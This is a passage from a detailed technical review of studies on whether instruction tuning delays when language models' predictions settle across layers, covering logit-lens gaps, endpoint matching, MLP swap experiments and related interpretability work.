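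On the tuned models' own text, the difference is 1.181 nats when the template is used. Adding the template accounts for 0.632 nats of that, a little over half, and closer to two thirds after endpoint matching. Only the tuned model's input changes in this comparison, so this part of the delay appears when the input looks like a chat and can't be a fixed property of the model's weights.

Without the template and at matched endpoints, a difference of 0.202 nats remains. This is the study's best candidate for a single measure of what post-training did to the weights, because both models get the same tokens in the same format and their final predictions are equally sharp. It is about a sixth of the unmatched difference with the template and less than half of the +0.425 in the earlier table, but its interval is still well above zero.

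Even this number is uncertain for two reasons. The tuned model without its template is working outside the format it was trained for, so some of the delay could come from the unfamiliar input. Zhou also doesn't report results for the base model with the chat template, which would help test whether unfamiliar input delays settling. If the base model also settled later with the template, part of what looks like a trained response to the template would be a reaction to strange tokens.

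The other difficulty is that the two columns control for different things. The first compares the models at the same positions, where their confidence may differ. The second matches the models on confidence but may compare different positions, so some of the 0.202 may come from pairing easy tokens in the base model with harder ones in the tuned model.

### When the base model writes the text

The study's weakest results are in the lower half of the table, which covers the base models' text. Before matching, the tuned models still appear to settle later on this text, by 0.610 nats with the template and 0.429 without. After matching, the differences are 0.025 and 0.012, and both intervals include zero. Matching removed nearly all of the difference here, compared with about half on the tuned models' text. This suggests that on the base models' text, the tuned models mostly just had sharper final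 predictions.

Taken at face value, the test rules out a delay as large as the one seen on the tuned models' text, so noise alone doesn't explain why the intervals include zero. With the template, the interval's upper end is 0.233, far below the 0.548 that the same comparison gave on the tuned models' text. Without the template, the upper end is 0.064, less than a third of the corresponding 0.202.

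Zhou doesn't take this result at face value because the matching fell short of the standard he had set in advance. At worst, the two groups still differed by 0.155 standard deviations on one of the endpoint properties, compared with 0.061 in the first replay. He doesn't give the direction of that imbalance. The true difference would be even smaller than reported if the tuned models' endpoints were still sharper, and larger if they were flatter. Assuming a linear relation, the imbalance could hide a delay of half a nat only if the late gap changed by more than three nats per standard deviation of the endpoint property. That seems a lot when the entire unmatched difference was 0.6. Hiding the smaller delay of about 0.2 nats would take a little over one nat per standard deviation, which is easier to believe.

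The intervals in this half are also strangely wide. Before matching, the interval with the template spans almost a full nat, compared with 0.06 on the tuned models' text. Zhou doesn't explain the change. Resampling whole model families instead of prompts would widen the intervals, as would a few prompts with extreme values. If the families are responsible, the size of the difference varies considerably between them, and the narrow intervals elsewhere in the study make the difference look more likely to carry over to another model than it is.

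Zhou uses the second replay only as "same-sign support" for the first. That description fits the unmatched column, where all three differences are positive, but overstates the matched column, where two are close to zero and the third is negative. The matched values appear only in an appendix table, and a reader of the abstract would think the effect had survived every control.

### A property of the weights, or of the weights on chat text?

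If post-training slowed the late layers in general, the delay should appear on any text. Zhou's replays give little support for this once endpoints are matched. They fit better with a conditional delay, in which the tuned weights do extra work in the late layers when the input looks like an assistant's reply, and more still when the template marks it as one.

A plausible explanation is that a few hundred tokens of base-model text, which may read like a web page or a forum thread, are strong evidence that the tuned model is continuing a document and not answering a user. The model may then compute much as its base model does, and whatever post-training added to the late layers would have little effect. No one has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the delay should shrink over the course of a base-model continuation and grow over the course of a chat-style one. A researcher could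 check this with the same replay data by plotting the delay against position in the text.

The mismatch between easy and hard tokens could also explain this pattern, though less interestingly. Each model is more confident on its own writing. On the tuned model's text, matching therefore has to draw on a small and unusual set of confident base-model predictions, while on the base model's text the two models may be confident in much the same places. This would produce an apparent delay only on the tuned model's text, even if tuning had not changed how the late layers work. Matching retained at least 99 per cent of predictions in both replays, so few fell outside the shared range, but the matched predictions could still differ in kind.

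A better test would use text that neither model wrote, such as human-written answers to questions and encyclopedia articles. It would compare the late gap only at positions where both models favour the same next token with about the same confidence. A delay on the answers but not on the articles would support the conditional reading. If there were no delay on either, the token mix would be the more likely explanation.

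The distinction matters much more for claims about training than for describing how chat models behave in use. People use these models with the template and on the models' own text, and under those conditions the difference at matched endpoints is 0.548 nats. The claim that "instruction tuning makes models decide later" suggests a lasting change in the network, but the replays show a delay that depends heavily on the network's input.

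### How much rests on one study

The paper is a single-author preprint from May 2026. Its dense models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the systems most people use, and the curves don't show whether the delay grows or shrinks with size. The intervals that come from resampling prompts measure how stable the result is for these particular models, not how likely it is to hold for others.

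The released pairs also differ in nearly everything that might affect the delay. Zhou (2026) writes in a companion paper, *Same Targets, Different Computation*, that released models "confound data, objective, update size, and training history". The recipes in the table above range from supervised fine-tuning alone to three or four stages with different objectives. A delay common to all six pairs therefore shows at most that something in post-training tends to produce it.

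Zhou now puts less weight on the measure. yifan1207 treats the delay as background to newer experiments that swap layers between base and tuned models, and describes the KL divergence to a model's own final output as "endpoint-relative and no longer the headline causal claim". He hasn't withdrawn the finding. No revised version of the paper, direct replication or published critique appears to have come out by early December 2026.

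### What other researchers have found

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) also reports, in a short passage, that an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B came to resemble its final output later than its base model did. This is the closest thing to a second observation, but the pair is one that Zhou had already used.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied this question with sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", in which John is the one leaving although Mary is the nearer noun. They trained a small classifier to identify the right person from a model's internal vectors, and separately checked whether the model's own output step could do so from the same vectors. In preliminary experiments that pasted vectors between runs, the output step in instruction-tuned models could use the information only about ten layers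 after the classifier could. This fits the idea that post-training delays when a model converts information into a readable prediction, not when the information arrives. But the test set has 48 items in three languages, and most of the models are very small. A trained classifier will also usually find information before an untrained readout does, with or without post-training.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, comes closer to an independent check, with nine matched pairs of models and a different measure. Deng tests them on 278 pairs of short prompts that differ only in something like a negation, so that the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other. At each layer, Deng computes the difference between the two candidate answers' scores for each prompt, then subtracts the second prompt's difference from the first's to cancel any general preference for one of the words. In the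 middle layers the result often favours the wrong answer, and later layers correct it. To avoid relying on a lens, Deng also pastes the middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt and measures how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The table shows how much instruction tuning changed that push. A t value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unlikely by chance alone.

| Pair | Tuned minus base | t |
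|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

In Qwen2.5 models from 3 billion parameters up, instruction tuning made the middle layers more wrong and left more for the late layers to correct. The effect was weak in Mistral, slightly reversed in Llama 3, and indistinguishable from zero in Qwen3 8B. The final answers were at least 97 per cent correct throughout, so they did not reveal these differences. Deng attributes the pattern to differences in post-training recipes, which is reasonable but unproven, because the families also differ in pretraining.

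These results are compatible with Zhou's. A model can have no wrong preference in its middle layers and still take a long time to approach its final distribution, and single-word answers to short prompts differ greatly from chat. But the results make it doubtful that every family shifts in the same direction, and Zhou's pooled averages include models closely related to two of the families that showed no clear increase, Llama and Qwen3.

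Deng also measured Llama's wrong-answer push at 0.72 with the raw logit lens, but at 0.023 with the pasting test. Zhou's paired replay differences all come from the raw lens, and an error that large would cancel out of a comparison between a base model and its tuned version only if it affected both equally.

Deng reports a measure close to the layer of commitment for one pair, the base and official instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. It is the last depth at which the model's internal preference still disagrees with its final answer. On a set of held-out items, this depth was 47.9 per cent of the way through the layers in the base version and 47.5 per cent in the instruction-tuned version.

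## Why do other measurements show almost no shift?

Deng found a near-tie for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and two studies of how language models use their layers also found that instruction tuning changes very little. In one of them, which tested models with 48 and 64 layers, predictions formed at the same layer in the base and instruction-tuned versions, or one layer apart. These studies and Zhou's measured different parts of the computation, on different text, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

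### What effective depth measures

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deep models use their extra layers to build longer chains of computation or only to do the same work in smaller steps. A model's effective depth is roughly the number of layers that build these chains. The researchers ran several tests, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B and usually with ten school maths problems.

One probe compares what a layer adds to the residual stream with what the stream already holds. Writing $u_\ell$ for the sum of the layer's attention and MLP outputs, the cosine similarity is

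$$c_\ell = \frac{u_\ell \cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases existing content, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens that content. After a short early phase, the first half of Llama's layers mostly erased existing content. Around the middle, the value became positive as the layers began to strengthen it. At about the same point, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply, and it rose again only in the last few layers.

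A second probe skips one layer, by passing its input straight on, and measures how much every later layer's contribution changes. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half barely changed them. The late layers still mattered for the current token, because skipping one changed the output about as much as skipping an early one did. But when Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the change at later positions, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect. The logit lens also showed the final prediction beginning to emerge near the same midpoint.

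Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities of the current token and computes little that later steps reuse. The models did not shift more of their computation to later layers for harder maths problems or questions with more reasoning steps. Csordás and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the conference version of the paper, which adds OLMo 2 to the Llama and Qwen 3 models.

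One exception is Qwen 3 32B, which seemed to use all its layers and began combining information across positions only at about layer 40. Late layers may also do more than refine when a model writes freely. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing most layers does little harm if the test only compares the likelihoods of given answers, but that the middle and deep layers are indispensable when the model has to generate its answers.

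None of this rules out a delay. If the second half of the layers refines the current prediction, a delay in settling would occur there. An instruction-tuned model could switch from building to refining at the same layer as its base model and then refine more slowly.

Csordás and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with its instruction-tuned version and wrote that "instruction tuning has no influence on the model's behavior". In the caption to the same plots, they wrote more cautiously that tuning seems to make all layers somewhat more important for future predictions, while the contrast between the two halves remains. This version of the test measures only how skipping a layer affects *future* tokens, so the plots couldn't have shown Zhou's delay, which concerns the current token.

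### Three versions of Qwen2.5

Hu and colleagues test this more directly by reducing the lens curves to numbers. They compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 base models on long worked solutions from its larger model, R1. They measured effective depth with three rules. The cosine rule takes the layer where the similarity described above turns from negative to positive. The other two are the lens rules described earlier. One takes the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the other takes the layer where the overlap in top-five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

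Only the 14B and 32B models allow a clean comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions. Each cell gives the depth on everyday language, school maths and competition maths, in that order. Layer numbers start at 0, so the 14B models end at layer 47 and the 32B models at layer 63.

| Model | Cosine rule | KL rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
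| 14B instruction-tuned | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 14B reasoning | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |
| 32B base | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |
| 32B reasoning | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 | 61, 58, 58 |

The two lens rules give twelve comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model decides one layer later in three of them, one layer earlier in one, and at the same layer in the other eight, which averages to 0.17 layers later. The choice of task has a larger effect. Under the KL rule, the 32B base model's decision point differs by three layers between everyday language and school maths. Because the lens rules vary this much across tasks, a one-layer difference between models means little.

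The rows for smaller models seem to show a delay, but at 7B the base model's extra maths training could explain the difference by itself. By the KL rule, the 7B instruction-tuned model has an effective depth of 25 of 28 layers on all three tasks, against 23 for the "base" model. That base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised maths model, while the instruction-tuned model descends from the general Qwen2.5-7B.

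However, the small reasoning models should be compared with the maths models, which are their parents. At 7B, the reasoning model is one layer later than its parent in five of six lens comparisons. At 14B and 32B, the reasoning models are level with their parents or up to two layers earlier. Hu and colleagues see no meaningful change in either direction, and infer that these models reason better because they write longer chains of steps rather than because they compute more deeply for each token.

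Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, seem to find the opposite at 32B. They report that the correct answer's probability rises in the later layers, and that this pattern is stronger in the 32B reasoning model than in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size. At 7B the difference is much smaller. But they measured the probability of the final answer at the end of each reasoning step, where the next token is usually something else, so a model can show this pattern without settling late on its next token.

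### A delay that the thresholds would miss

The KL rule compares each curve with its own maximum. If post-training multiplied the whole curve by 1.3, the threshold would rise by the same factor and the measured depth would not change, even though the late gap had grown by 30 per cent. The rule can also miss a change late in the curve, as the table below shows using two invented 48-layer models that have a two-token vocabulary and end with the same distribution.

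| After layer | Base: probability of the final choice | Base: gap (nats) | Tuned: probability of the final choice | Tuned: gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 42 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 44 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 46 | 0.88 | <0.01 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 48 (final) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both models commit by layer 40. If both curves peak at 1.36, both also fall below half of that by layer 40. But if "settled" means a gap under 0.1 nats, the base model settles by layer 42 and the tuned model by layer 46. Between layers 40 and 46, the tuned model's gap is about 0.15 nats larger on average. The models would not differ under Hu and colleagues' KL rule or prediction depth, but a late gap like Zhou's would be clearly positive.

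Real models probably don't behave quite so neatly. In Zhou's data, the tuned models also changed their top token about 0.2 more times per token in the later layers, so they may commit slightly later. Even then, if each extra change delayed commitment by three layers, the average would rise by only 0.6 layers.

The overlap rule also shows almost no shift, but a threshold tied to the curve's maximum cannot explain this because the rule uses a fixed cut-off. The 14B base and instruction-tuned models both cross that cut-off at layer 45, and the last layer is 47, so there is hardly any room for a delay to appear.

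Crossings this late may reflect the lens more than the prediction. Both of Hu and colleagues' lens rules use the raw lens, which lagged far behind the tuned lens in Lombardo and colleagues' models. The rules may mostly detect the layer at which the vector takes a form that the output step can decode. Fine-tuning seems to leave the internal coordinates largely intact, at least in the LLaMA and Vicuna pair. A base model and its fine-tuned version would therefore cross at about the same layer, even if the prediction settled later in one of them.

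The early layers, which are hard to read, pose another risk for the KL rule. A change there could shift the maximum and so hide or create a difference in the late layers.

### How many layers is the gap worth?

Perhaps the delay is real but amounts to less than one layer where Hu and colleagues looked. Their own table allows a rough estimate. In the 14B base model, the KL curve reaches half its maximum at layer 40 on the first two tasks and must fall to zero by layer 47. If the maximum is $M$ nats, the average slope over those seven layers is

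$$\frac{M/2}{7} = \frac{M}{14}\ \text{nats per layer}.$$

With a maximum of 10 nats, that is about 0.7 nats per layer. In Zhou's replay of chat-model text, the matched differences are roughly 0.2 nats without the template and 0.55 with it, which would move the crossing by about 0.3 and 0.8 layers. In the 32B base model, the curve has only three to six layers left in which to fall, so the shifts would be even smaller. A rule that reports whole layers would often round such small shifts to zero. The observed average of 0.17 layers fits a small delay of this kind about as well as it fits no delay.

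The estimate depends on the curve's height. If the maximum were 5 nats, the larger difference would move the crossing by about 1.5 layers, which should be visible in the table. The slope near the crossing may also differ from the average. Still, a gap of a few tenths of a nat doesn't imply a delay of many layers at the half-maximum point, though it can in the curve's flat tail, as in the invented example. Whether the delay is "small in practice" depends on how closely a user needs the prediction to match the final distribution.

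### Different models and different text

Zhou's six pairs don't include any Qwen2.5 model, so the two studies might have sampled model families that respond differently to instruction tuning. The models also differ in size, since Zhou's largest dense model has 8 billion parameters. But Deng's test showed clear effects of tuning in both Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, so it is unlikely that tuning had no effect on these models.

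In his companion paper, Zhou exchanged layers between the two versions of the 32B model and found another change. The tuned model's late layers favoured its own next token over the base model's by 1.3 logits more when given the tuned model's earlier computation than when given the base model's. Post-training therefore changed how this pair's late layers work, even though the depths Hu and colleagues measured barely changed.

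Which model family appears to shift depends on what one measures. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied very confident answers, where base and tuned models both commit more than 85 per cent of the way through their layers. For correct answers, tuning moved the average commitment layer from 27.19 to 27.26 in Mistral-7B, but from 31.59 to 35.35 in Qwen3-8B. Deng, by contrast, found the larger change in Mistral.

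The text could matter more than the family. The method Hu and colleagues follow appears to have models read a benchmark's questions and answers rather than text the models wrote, and their description of the experiments doesn't mention a chat template. If the delay occurs mainly on chat-like input, as Zhou's replays suggest, a comparison on plain benchmark text should find little of it, even with a perfect measure.

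The evidence suggests that the results differ because of how they were measured, rather than because of a real disagreement about the models. Hu and colleagues' rules could easily miss a gap of the size Zhou reports, and there is good evidence that tuning changed their Qwen2.5 models in other ways. It's harder to say how much of the near-tie comes from coarse thresholds and how much from the text, because no one has varied the two separately.

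### A comparison that would decide

One could start by applying the half-maximum rule to the curves from Zhou's six pairs. If the base and tuned models again cross the threshold at nearly the same layer, while their late gaps still differ, then the rule misses the delay. If the tuned models cross clearly later, then the near-absence of a shift in the other measurements must be due to the models or the text.

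The fuller test would measure the late gap in nats for the clean Qwen2.5 pairs at 14B and 32B, on both benchmark text and chat-model replies, under the controls set out earlier. It would use fixed thresholds such as 1, 0.3 and 0.1 nats instead of half the maximum, interpolate between layers to detect shifts of less than one layer, and report prediction depth separately.

A delay on every kind of text would mean that the original thresholds were too coarse to detect it, while a delay only on chat replies would suggest that the input explains why the original measurements showed almost no shift. If there were no delay even on chat replies with the template, Qwen2.5 would be a real exception, and Zhou's finding would apply to fewer models than his six pairs suggest.

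## Which layers carry the delay?

The MLPs in roughly the last 40 per cent of the layers affect the delay more than any other part of the network that Zhou tested. Zhou swapped MLPs between base models and their tuned versions and measured how the late gap changed. The gap narrowed when he replaced a tuned model's late MLPs with the base model's, both in his main experiment and in a rerun. When he put tuned late MLPs into a base model, the gap widened clearly in the main experiment but hardly at all in the rerun. It is therefore uncertain whether tuned late MLPs can produce the delay without other tuned layers.

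### Running one model's MLPs inside the other

Because a base model and its tuned version share an architecture, an MLP from one fits into the same place in the other. To put tuned MLPs into a base model, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a block of layers, such as layers 19 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0.
2. Replace the base model's MLPs in that block with the tuned model's, and leave the attention and all other layers alone.
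3. Feed the same tokens to the original base model and to the hybrid.
4. Average each model's convergence gap over the last 20 per cent of the layers, and subtract the base model's average from the hybrid's.

Inside the block, the hybrid computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\mathrm{base}}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{tuned}}_\ell.$$

Zhou calls placing tuned MLPs in the base model a graft. The reverse, placing base MLPs in the tuned model, is a swap. In a graft, the tuned MLP receives a vector produced by base layers, so it may produce a different output than it would in the tuned model.

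The two directions of exchange test different things. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference for activations exchanged between runs. A part is sufficient for a behaviour if pasting it in restores the behaviour, and necessary if overwriting it breaks the behaviour. The same logic applies to exchanged weights.

Tuned early layers might mark a text as an assistant's reply, and tuned late MLPs might respond by revising the prediction for longer. In that case, replacing the tuned late MLPs with the base model's would remove the delay, but grafting the tuned ones into the base model would not create it, because the base model never makes the mark. Alternatively, two blocks might each be able to cause the delay alone. Grafting either one into the base model would then create the delay, while replacing either one in the tuned model would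 change little. An experiment in only one direction could not distinguish these cases from one in which the late MLPs produce the delay by themselves.

### The late block has the largest effect

Zhou compared three overlapping blocks of layers, each covering about 40 per cent of the model's depth. In Llama 3.1 8B they were layers 0 to 12, 9 to 21 and 19 to 31. The table gives the change in the late gap, in nats, averaged over the five dense pairs. He left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite because its router makes MLP swaps hard to interpret.

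| Exchange | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs in the base model (graft) | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs in the tuned model (swap) | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late block has the largest effect in both directions, and its effect has the expected sign in every family:

| Pair | Late graft | Late swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.609 | −0.822 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.491 | −1.015 |
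| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.310 | −0.291 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.115 | −0.273 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.181 | −0.142 |

Gemma and Qwen account for much of the average late-block effect. Without them, the mean graft effect is about +0.20 nats and the mean swap effect about −0.24, close to the five-family average for swapping the middle block. Zhou tabulates only the late block by family, so we can't tell from these numbers whether it has the largest effect in every pair. He also doesn't report the original difference between the models on the same text and layers, so we can't calculate what share of the delay the late MLPs explain.

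The comparison favours the late block because its layers include the ones where Zhou measures the gap, whereas a change in the early block must first pass through many unaltered layers. Any disturbance so close to the output might widen the gap. To test this, Zhou replaced the change that the tuned late MLPs make to the residual stream with a matched random one, using 120 prompts per family and three random seeds. The real graft widened the gap by 0.327 nats, and the random change widened it by 0.003 nats.

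This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that only the size of the disturbance matters. But the control is fairly easy to pass, because the residual stream has thousands of dimensions and a random change will mostly point in directions that barely affect the prediction. A tougher control would use MLPs from a model with unrelated extra training, such as more pretraining on computer code.

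The random control also can't rule out sharpening, which can widen the gap by itself. Tuned late MLPs might sharpen the base model's output, and base late MLPs might flatten the tuned model's, which would produce both late-block results without any change in timing. There is no reason to expect a random disturbance to sharpen the output, so the control would not reproduce this effect. Zhou reports no endpoint-matched figures for the exchanges and no count of later changes in the top token. Either would help distinguish a delay from a change in confidence.

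### A rerun with other windows

Zhou then repeated the exchanges with six windows in and around the late layers, on 600 prompts with 128 forced tokens each. The results considerably weaken his claim. The table again shows the change in the gap over the last 20 per cent of the layers, in nats.

| Window | Graft | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width, before the late window | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| Full late window | +0.070 | −0.625 |
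| Front half of the late window | +0.008 | −0.352 |
| Centre half | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Last half | +0.050 | −0.443 |
| Last quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

With the full late window, the graft effect falls to +0.070 nats, about a fifth of the original figure, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.189. This appears to be the same window as in the main experiment, so a difference in width can't easily explain the drop. Zhou doesn't give a reason, but the two runs may differ in their prompts or text.

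The graft effect is clearer when averaged over all the edited layers, at +0.365 nats (0.108 to 0.629). The last 20 per cent of the network makes up roughly half of this late window and averages only +0.070, so the first half must average about +0.66. In this run, the tuned MLPs kept the base model further from its final prediction for several layers, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end.

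The swap result is better supported. Putting base MLPs in the tuned model's full late window reduces its gap by 0.625 nats, with an interval of 0.201 to 1.076. But the swap provides little evidence that the late layers are special. Swaps in four half-width windows, which range from just before the late window to the end of the stack, each reduce the gap by 0.35 to 0.44 nats, and the one before the late window reduces it slightly more than two of the three inside it.

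It is still reasonable to conclude that the tuned models' late gap depends on their late MLPs, subject to the reservation about sharpening. The evidence that these MLPs can create a delay inside a base model is much weaker, and there is no sign of a sharp boundary where the delay begins. Zhou reads the rerun similarly, calling the late MLPs the strongest handle he tested but not a self-contained module.

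We would expect this difference between the two directions if the late MLPs relied on earlier tuned computation. Zhou's companion paper supports this explanation with experiments that exchange whole late stacks. The tuned late layers usually have more effect when they follow the tuned model's own early layers.

### What the swap does to Gemma's answers

A change in the convergence gap may not be visible to a user. To test whether the late swap changes what a model writes, Zhou had Gemma 3 4B freely generate answers of up to 512 tokens, both intact and with the base model's late MLPs. He chose Gemma because it has large late-block effects in both directions, so the other families would probably show smaller effects.

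| Measure | Intact tuned model | With base late MLPs | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred on assistant-style prompts | 94.7% | 5.3% | 225 |
| Preferred on safety and format prompts | 93.3% | 6.7% | 75 |
| Assistant-style score | 4.73 | 3.93 | 225 |
| Follows the requested format | 57.4% | 41.2% | 68 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 51.7% | 48.3% | 60 |
| Reasoning problems, exact answer | 85.0% | 92.5% | 40 |

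The judges, comparing answers blind, strongly preferred the intact model. General damage from the swap is unlikely to explain this, because swapping the early MLPs left the style score at 4.75 and swapping the late ones did not make the reasoning answers worse. However, the samples are very small, with two fewer correct knowledge answers out of 60 and three more correct reasoning answers out of 40, so a real loss of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

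The case study suggests that Gemma's late MLPs contribute a lot to its manner as an assistant and less to its knowledge. It doesn't show that settling later improves the answers, because the swap changes both what the late MLPs add to the prediction and when the prediction settles. Zhou also notes that grafts gave noisier behavioural results across the five families, so there is less clear evidence that tuned late MLPs make a base model behave like an assistant.

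### Other evidence on where tuning changes a model

Independent studies also find large differences between base and tuned models in the late layers, at least on some inputs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. For each model, they took the vector at the last token of each text after each layer and listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. They counted the models as similar at a layer if their lists overlapped. The two versions were similar at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts from an instruction-following test.

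This fits Zhou's replays, in which the delay nearly vanished on text that a base model wrote. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning targets, or that the developers may have trained only those layers. A less interesting possibility is that, after an instruction, a base model continues the prompt while the tuned model starts a reply. Late vectors largely encode the next token, so they would differ whichever layer the two computations first diverged in.

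At first glance, supervised fine-tuning also seems to change the late layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32B model, the similarity between the two versions, on a scale with a maximum of 1, stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13B model, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

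Yet training the late layers alone worked badly, even though those layers had changed most. Zhao and colleagues froze the models and trained small added matrices in selected fifths of the layers. On school maths, training only the second fifth of OLMo 2 7B gave 37.5 per cent accuracy, against 28 per cent for training all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for all layers. They also swapped blocks between base and fine-tuned models. The middle blocks did best, but the reported accuracy differences were only 0.001 to 0.003, too small to tell us much. Learning maths problems is also a different task from becoming a chat assistant.

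The answer can also depend on the training task. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, each on a different task. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a vector as a combination of a few interpretable features, and found that the features drifted most at layer 22 in every copy. But safety training switched 30 features on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because Chopra counted the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The results also come from a single small model.

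For some behaviours, the evidence for earlier layers is better. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, then joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. He scored the answers by their sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and negative when a model tends to swap the two labels. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of Apertus, an open 32-layer model, from 0.43 to −0.04. A model with the first 8 layers of the base model and the other 24 of the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50.

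If fine-tuning had changed only the last stage of the computation, the upper layers should have determined these scores. OLMo 2 7B gave a similar result on the same texts, but 8 early fine-tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the change in either model on short chat messages. The models were also close to guessing on the textbook summaries, where small disturbances can reorder the answers.

Instruction tuning also seems to change the effect of user opinions on Llama 3.1 8B mainly in earlier components. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, before and after tuning. The late heads had almost the same effects in both versions. The effect of the ten early heads that were strongest after tuning more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Selecting heads by their strength after tuning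 exaggerates the increase, but when the effects of all the early heads after tuning are plotted against their effects before, the fitted line is still a third steeper than it would be if tuning had changed nothing.

Even for refusals, post-training does not consistently shift MLP contributions towards the last layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that post-training strengthened the MLP contributions that promote refusal in all six pairs tested, but the share of those contributions coming from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two pairs.

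### Why the largest lever may not be the source

An exchange experiment measures how much the result changes when one part is swapped and the rest stays fixed. This helps locate where a change would affect the result, but the part with the largest effect may only be responding to information from elsewhere in the model. In the hypothetical case where early layers mark an assistant's reply, putting base MLPs in the late block would remove the delay even though the difference began much earlier.

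Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give a real example of two places with similar effects in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They measured how much a hint such as "I think the answer is B" raises the probability of a wrong answer in checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they replaced each checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers with those from the other checkpoint. This moved the hint's effect 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

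In Tulu the six layers were 10 to 15, but some randomly chosen sets that included layer 17 moved the effect just as far, by 63 to 74 per cent. Layer 17 contains an attention head that helps turn the hint into an answer. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin excluded layer 17 and the other layers known to be involved, each of 20 new random sets per model moved the effect by less than 30 per cent. The size of the shift alone could not have shown whether the original change was in the middle layers or in layer 17.

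The best place to intervene can also differ from where information is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts that the open model GPT-J got right. For each fact, they damaged the input and restored the vectors from an undamaged run, one group of layers at a time, to see which layers brought back the correct answer. They then edited the MLP weights at different layers to replace the fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the results of the restoration test raised this only to 94.8 per cent, so the test was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

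Laubrock similarly warns that the weights of his early layers are enough to carry the difference into another model, but that this doesn't prove those layers compute it. The same caution applies to Zhou's late MLPs. His MLP exchanges also leave each model's attention in place, including in early layers. If early attention passes the late MLPs a signal that the text is a chat, exchanging the early MLPs would not remove that signal from the tuned model, and the small effects of the early block would provide little evidence about it.

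## Is alignment training the cause, and which stage of it?

Nobody has yet shown that alignment training causes the delay. The released models that Zhou compared differ from their base models in data, objectives and amount of training, and any of these could change the layer at which predictions settle.

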